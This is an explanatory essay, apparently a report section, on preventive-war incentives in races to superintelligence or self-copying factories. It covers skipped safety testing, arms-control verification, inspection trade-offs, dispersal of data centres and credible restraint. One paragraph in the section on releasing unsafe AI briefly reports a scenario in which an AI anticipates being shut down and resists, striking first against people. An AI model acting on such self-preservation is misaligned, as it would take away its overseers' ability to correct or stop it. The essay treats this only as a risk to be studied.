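*The Manhattan Trap* describes a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the states that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict. According to the paper, a state without a treaty protecting its independence could see a rival's use of the technology as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. This seems to contradict Burdette and Demelash, who thought attacks to prevent a monopoly were the less likely kind. However, players in a game about radically transformative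 AI are asked to accept that such AI is possible and important, while real leaders could remain unsure until it was too late to act.

### Does racing invite an attack?

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. The usual reason for racing is that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If so, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States succeeds. Otherwise, the United States has much less to gain from racing.

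They then ask what would have to be true for China not to attack. The United States might mislead China about its progress, but this would mean keeping a huge project secret from skilled intelligence services for years. Or China might think its own chances of winning the race were good enough to make an attack unnecessary. That would protect the United States only while the race was close, because China would have less reason to wait once the United States pulled clearly ahead.

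The argument identifies a real tension, but an AI lead could be valuable enough to justify heavy investment without threatening a rival's survival. In that case, racing might be worthwhile but an attack would not. Companies are also building AI for commercial reasons, so a government can gain much of the benefit without declaring a race.

American policy could create the threat it is meant to counter. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended that the United States pursue AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming more important in China but does not guide the AI community there as it does in Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. But if China concluded that the United States was seeking permanent dominance, it might begin to race or prepare to sabotage the American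 project.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could also improve strategic stability and so make war less likely, in her essay *Racing Toward Clarity*, part of a collection by Kreps and colleagues. The main danger may lie in the period before AGI, when governments cannot tell who is ahead or what a lead is worth, and faster progress would end that period sooner. Rendall and colleagues cite her essay for the possibility that AGI would reduce the misjudgements that lead to war.

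Shortening the ambiguous period makes an attack less likely only if the yearly risk does not rise too much. If the risk is 5 per cent a year and the period lasts ten years, the total risk is about 40 per cent. If a race shortens the period to two years, the total risk is lower only if the yearly risk stays below about 23 per cent. A race could easily push it above that, because it makes the expected power shift faster and gives governments less time to negotiate.

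The danger may not end with the ambiguous period either. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a state is more tempted to attack once it has a monopoly on AGI and sees a rival getting close. Kreps's argument is strongest if both states reach AGI at nearly the same time. If one gets there well ahead, racing only makes the more dangerous stage start sooner.

### Releasing unsafe AI instead of attacking

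Instead of going to war, a trailing side that fears losing the race can shorten its safety tests and deploy a system before it knows whether the system will obey. This resembles the first half of Gubrud's case, in which the trailing side starts its buildup early, but here the danger comes from the technology as well as from the rival's response.

Suppose a government has a nearly finished system. If it uses the system now, it will win the race, but there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that makes the outcome worthless. If it waits a year for more testing, the risk of catastrophe falls to 5 per cent, whoever wins, but its rival has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The government values its own victory at 1 and its rival's at 0.3. Using the system now has an expected value of 0.80 and waiting has one of about 0.55, so the government accepts the risk.

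If the government thought it could live well with a rival's victory and valued that outcome at 0.9, waiting would be worth 0.89 and it would finish the tests. Fear of what a victorious rival might do is therefore dangerous even if it never leads to an attack, because it can lead the government to act before the tests are finished. Part of that risk falls on countries that have no say in the decision, so the government may give it too little weight.

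A government might prefer the gamble of skipping safety tests to attacking a rival. It doesn't have to locate the rival's data centres or get past their defences, and it can present the release of its own system as ordinary progress. Nuclear weapons might deter it from bombing a rival, but they do little to stop it from skipping tests in its own laboratories. The risk of war could therefore be low while the risk from poorly tested AI is high. Rendall and colleagues treat the race to the bottom on safety as a central danger of competition over AGI.

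They also describe a first-strike problem between people and AI. People might be unable to stop a system once it became much more capable than them, so they would have to shut it down before then. The AI could anticipate this and resist. Both sides might then have an incentive to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. It is uncertain whether AI will have goals that conflict with human ones, and a hurried release would leave less time to find out.

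### Reasons to doubt that war will follow

Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but give several reasons to doubt that states would do so over AI. One is that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency could make war less likely, but it could also make governments less careful about losing control of AI.

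It may not last. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, and Stokes assumes that officials should prepare for AGI before it arrives. Such statements are far from a decision to attack, but governments are at least hearing that a great deal depends on the outcome.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's programme. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Neither seems likely to go to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. American leaders decided not to attack China's nuclear facilities in 1964, even though China was much weaker than it is now and the purpose of its programme was much clearer than that of an AI programme.

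The authors do not rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. But the evidence of such improvement would mostly be inside the rival's laboratories. A government might never get it, or might get it only after the AI had become strong enough to protect itself.

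War could also start in a more familiar way, over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Neither government would have to decide that AGI alone was worth fighting over. Fear of falling behind could make the existing dispute harder to settle, much as Fearon expected first-strike advantages to do. Once fighting began, data centres on both sides would become targets.

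## What could reduce the incentive to strike first?

Governments can try to give each side earlier warning of a rival's buildup, reduce what an attack would achieve, or make peace less frightening for the side that falls behind. Some measures that help with one of these aims hinder another.

### Limits on mass production

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud admitted that it is easy to dismiss a ban on making weapons with assemblers as unverifiable, but he thought states could verify a limit on quantity. In his view, the main threat was the quantity of weapons a rival might build, and states could promise not to build large quantities or prepare the facilities to do so. Each state would let its treaty partners keep agreed monitoring equipment on its territory.

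The amount of warning depends on how quickly production can double. Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 weapons, and one side cheats with a single hidden self-copying machine to gain a 4 to 1 lead. It needs 3,000 more weapons, or about 11.5 doublings. That takes more than eleven years if production doubles every year, but less than three hours if it doubles every 15 minutes. Annual inspections would be enough at the slower rate, but the faster one would require continuous monitoring and a response prepared in advance.

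Gubrud's proposal would probably work best for early assemblers, because inspectors could look for their special feedstocks and vats of fluid. He expected mature assemblers to take their materials from the environment and build any facilities they needed.

He also thought a weak treaty would not survive a serious crisis, because even a threat of force could make states withdraw. Controls would therefore be much easier to set up in peacetime. But the only natural supporters of arms control are people who fear war, and they are fewest in peacetime.

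Apart from continued nuclear disarmament, Gubrud's first priority was a global treaty to ban placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and targeting objects in space from the ground. He expected orbit to be one of the places where striking first would give the greatest advantage.

Finding a violation helps only if somebody acts on it. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP, 2026). This is a partisan view of the record. Such hesitation would be more dangerous with fast production, because a government that waited for a few doublings would already be outnumbered.

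### Banning weapons before they exist

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, worked out a more detailed scheme for *preventive arms control*, which means limiting a military technology before armed forces adopt it. *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann 2005) describes the process. Researchers first study the technology and its military uses. They then judge whether it would endanger existing treaties, military stability or people, and design limits that inspectors can check.

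Altmann recommended banning nearly all mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres and self-contained sensors smaller than about 3 to 5 centimetres. Armies could use such machines for the secret peacetime infiltration that Gubrud described. A size limit is simple to check because inspectors can look at equipment without learning how it works. But the limit applies to weapons and sensors, and would not reveal a hidden stock of microscopic assemblers.

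Altmann also wanted to ban reusable armed vehicles without a crew. He included remotely controlled ones because an owner could later make them autonomous with a software change that inspectors could not practically check. Most armed forces had no such vehicles in 2005, but many now have armed drones, so it is too late for this ban to be preventive.

Terrorists would not sign any of these agreements, but Altmann argued that limits on advanced countries would still help, because terrorists were unlikely to develop such weapons themselves and would more probably get them from those countries. He accepted that in the long term the world would need very intense inspection rights and international criminal law.

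### When inspections reveal targets

Arms control is rare even though it could save both sides a great deal of money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state can remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who see enough to reassure their government may also see enough to help it plan an attack.

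Suppose two states equally share something worth 1. One of them could gain 0.3 by arming in secret, but would lose 0.1 if caught. It will refrain from arming only if inspectors have at least a 75 per cent chance of catching it.

Now suppose that inspections also improve the inspecting state's chance of winning a war. This chance is 50 per cent without inspections and rises by 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to the chance of detecting cheating. If war costs the inspecting state 0.2, it will attack once its chance of winning passes 70 per cent, which happens when the chance of detection passes 50 per cent. Any inspections good enough to prevent cheating would therefore lead that state to attack, so no deal is possible. If inspections revealed half as much about targets, a deal would work.

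Coe and Vaynman also found that if monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, some deal would always be possible, however quickly a state could arm. But very fast production requires closer monitoring, which usually reveals more. Their model assumes that inspections never lead to false accusations.

Concerns about what inspections could reveal have complicated several arms control negotiations. Iraq feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany remained inferior. The most successful agreements of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

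Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The arms races Coe and Vaynman studied accounted for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows how widespread the problem is, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the problem caused.

Weapons in orbit might be a good subject for a treaty, since launches are hard to hide, but it is difficult to define what counts as a weapon. Altmann notes that a small satellite could destroy another by colliding with it, or could dock and tamper with it.

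### The danger of very low limits

In 1997 Gubrud wanted to complete nuclear disarmament, although he had argued that nuclear weapons might stabilise a confrontation between states with assemblers. He thought it inexcusable to keep the risk of nuclear war when the major powers had so little to fight about. That argument is weaker now because they have more to fight about.

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, asked what would happen if war broke out after every country had given up nuclear weapons. The former nuclear powers would still know how to build bombs. A government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a refrigerator's freezer, and a responsible government would assume that others had done so. Each would race to rebuild, and the first to finish a few weapons could bomb its rivals' facilities or threaten to. Schelling expected a dozen or so countries to keep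 "hair-trigger mobilization plans", with their targets already chosen.

Ten extra warheads make little difference if both sides already have 100 well-hidden ones, but they give the side that builds them a monopoly if neither had any. Coe and Vaynman similarly note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating changes the balance less.

Schelling worried about proposals to store warheads away from their missiles under international inspection. An attacker would know where the warheads were and could disable the force by hitting the warheads, the missiles or the roads between them.

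He suggested that if a race to rebuild began, the rivals might agree to rearm together, up to small deterrent forces, using the existing disarmament inspections. The same idea could apply to self-copying factories. A treaty that allowed each side a modest, well-protected force would leave less to gain from cheating than one that allowed none. But such a force would help for only a few extra doublings, so the factories would still need monitoring.

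### Verifying AI projects

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says AI inspectors would have to establish that a country's declared systems lack the forbidden abilities, or reliably refuse to use them, and that the country is not hiding other powerful systems. Both are hard to show. Anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, so inspectors would also have to check that nobody had altered it since their last visit. To rule out secret systems, they might have to track most of the country's large computing facilities.

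These inspections create the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a complete list of data centres is also a list of targets, and an inspector who studied a model closely might learn how to build one. The problem may be milder in the United States, where private companies own most of the facilities and the press reports on them, than in a more secretive country such as China.

Engineers have proposed building the checks into the chips. Such hardware could enforce agreed limits without showing an inspector everything a computer was doing, but in 2025 its proponents thought it might take several years to develop. It would also have to distinguish dangerous research from useful research. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma, in which states may want to limit a technology's military uses but don't want to lose its civilian ones.

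In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can also make arms control more likely. States that had relied on informal understandings may then want a lightly monitored agreement, while states that had expected deception may risk one with intensive verification.

### Should rivals know who is ahead?

Better information might make a technology race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states developing a dangerous technology. Each chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The winner uses the technology, and if it has neglected safety, a disaster may harm both states.

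Rivals compete less and take more care if they learn that they are far apart, but both cut safety to win if they learn that they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning.

In the extreme case, the state with the better performance always wins. Suppose a state that loses to its rival forgoes 0.9 of the value of winning. If the leader is ahead by 0.45 on the model's scale of capability, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the leader is ahead by only 0.09, it is 90 per cent. With a lead of 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

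Revealing who leads the race made a disaster less likely than keeping it secret did, except in highly decisive races, where it made one more likely. In the paper's main example, the effect reversed at about the point where a performance lead of 0.1 gave a 65 per cent chance of winning.

One of the paper's historical cases is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup, although the danger in that race was nuclear war rather than an accident with a new technology.

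The model leaves out preventive war, and including it could reverse the advice. In the model, a trailing state that learns it is hopelessly behind can only slow down, but a real state might attack while it still could. Evidence that two rivals are close should make such an attack less tempting, but it also gives both a reason to skip safety tests. Chinese AI models are six to nine months behind American ones, so openness about AI might reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of an accident.

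Lower hostility could also reduce the incentive. In another model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### Making a strike achieve less

A state can also protect itself without knowing much about its rival. In Fearon's model, with the earlier figures for patience and the cost of war, a declining power does not attack if its chance of winning a war now is 30 per cent or less, however weak it expects to become. A defender can therefore prevent an attack by reducing the rival's chance of winning to that level, without making an attack hopeless.

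Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this thinking to the United States in their RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

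Spreading computing power over more sites could reduce the incentive to strike first by shortening the delay an attack causes. Suppose an attacker can destroy eight data centres. If the victim has ten of equal size, it loses 80 per cent of its computing power, which would take about 16 months to replace if capacity doubles every seven months. If it spreads the same capacity equally over 40 sites, it loses 20 per cent and recovers in a little over two months, a delay that would hardly justify a war.

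In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes an alternative to threats of sabotage that centres on resilience. He would have the United States hide, disperse, harden and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society to keep working through cyberattacks and other disruption. He also wants any attacker to expect retaliation by many different means. He compares this to the second-strike forces of the Cold War.

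Resilience has the great advantage of requiring no trust or treaty. But hidden and scattered data centres are harder to inspect, so a state that follows Mazarr's advice makes its rival less certain of what that state is building. Mazarr also wants the United States to offer transparency. The country can be both resilient and transparent only if it can reveal how much computing power it has without revealing where all of it is.

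Countering a rival's weapons, the second half of the Rideout strategy, can make a state's own first strike more attractive, as nationwide missile defences can. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration had several aims in negotiating the treaty, and states may seek military advantage from arms control as well as stability or disarmament. A rival asked to give up a defence may reasonably wonder which of these the other side is seeking.

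### Can the leader promise restraint?

The side that expects to fall behind may be less afraid if it believes the leader will not exploit its lead. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy their independence, even if it could.

In one model, the leader may be restrained or aggressive, and the rival doesn't know which. The leader sends a signal, then the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it.

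To show goodwill credibly, the technological leader must accept a penalty that it will suffer only if it breaks its word. The penalty must be at least as large as the gain from dominance. If dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive leader, a loss of reputation worth 3 will not stop it. Spending money on a gesture of goodwill does not work, because an aggressive leader has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war and would spend the money too.

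Patell and Guest give two reasons why promises made now may not hold later. AI could make the leader so powerful that today's penalties seem trivial. The leader's intentions could also change, because new people take office or because power changes those already in office.

The prospects for avoiding a first strike are better if the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose the rival rates the harm from war at 2 and the harm from domination by the United States at 10, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. It sees an 80 per cent chance that AI can give a country enough of an advantage to dominate, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get that advantage and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. Multiplied together, these give a 24 per cent chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If American restraint lowers the perceived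 chance of abuse to 40 per cent, the total falls to about 19 per cent, and the rival waits. A modest change in beliefs can be enough to prevent an attack, and it needs to last only until the rival catches up or the situation changes in some other way.

Shared benefits would also make peace more attractive. If American AI cured diseases everywhere, other countries would lose something by stopping it. In Fearon's first example, the declining side would have kept the peace if it had received everything in the first year and could count on a third of the benefits in later years instead of a fifth.

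Mazarr tentatively proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but the promises could be a basis for other steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

Mazarr thinks there is time for this because AI will advance unevenly, through many small steps, none of which will give either country complete dominance. Most reports he has seen agree that Chinese experts do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. He concedes that a single, profound threshold could change this. Gubrud's advice to agree on controls before a confrontation also applies here, since a promise made during a crisis would be much harder to believe.

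### What a leader could later reverse

Patell and Guest consider measures ranging from ordinary diplomacy to devices nobody has built. A determined leader could get around most of them.

| Measure | How the leader could escape it |
|---|---|
| Public promises | Break them and accept the damage to its reputation |
| Appointing cautious officials | Replace them |
| Training AI to respect other states' sovereignty | Retrain it or build another system |
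| Requiring Congress to approve a first strike | Change the law or find an exception |
| Keeping AI chips in another country | Replace them at home or seize them |
| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | Deceive their sensors or build ordinary weapons |
| Automatic penalties for a first strike | Disable the trigger or build systems outside it |
| Giving rivals the technology | None, once they can use it themselves |

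Legal measures can easily leave exceptions. A bill introduced in Congress in 2014 would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict, defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A first strike by machines might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. The president can also delay telling most of Congress about covert operations.

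The United States could offer a more concrete guarantee by keeping some of its chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. That country could destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But even if the United States kept 30 per cent of its computing power there, losing it would set the country back less than four months at the present rate of growth, a small setback compared with the benefit of lasting dominance. Patell and Guest acknowledge that keeping enough chips abroad to deter an aggressive leader may be politically impossible.

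The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties. A participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to stop them. A penalty that switched off a country's military data centres would need far more reliable evidence, because a rival could gain a great deal by faking a violation.

Sharing technology is the hardest measure to reverse, but it also requires the leader to give up the most. A leader that shares its best AI loses some of its ability to defend itself, and it can't take the technology back if the rival turns out to be aggressive. It might share only enough to keep the gap small, which would reduce the rival's fear of domination but could make the race closer and less safe.

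### A single security system

Gubrud did not think arms control would be enough in the long run. He wrote that the only way to avoid a war between states with assemblers was an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". Under this system, nations would learn to live without massive arsenals, accept intrusive inspections and cooperate militarily. They would agree on common laws and keep the right to make their own local ones.

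Such a system could solve the commitment problem, because states would no longer have to rely on each other's promises. It could also make inspections less threatening, since a state with no armed rivals would have fewer military secrets to protect.

Gubrud conceded that a world government "could become a global tyranny". He hoped to avoid this through mutual agreement and local self-rule, but did not explain what would stop the central authority from breaking the agreement. The authority would need enough force to defeat any state that rearmed in secret, and if self-copying factories or advanced AI existed, it would need that force ready at all times. Whoever controlled the authority would have a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Restraining it would require the measures that Patell and Guest suggest for a dominant country, and these would be harder to enforce because no outside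 power could threaten to resist.

The transition to a common security system could also be dangerous. A state that expected to lose its independence, or expected a rival to control the new authority, would have a reason to fight before the system was complete. Gubrud thought that the first country to develop assemblers would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented any competitor from rising. Countries invited to join a common security system might see little difference between the invitation and an attempt to impose such an order.
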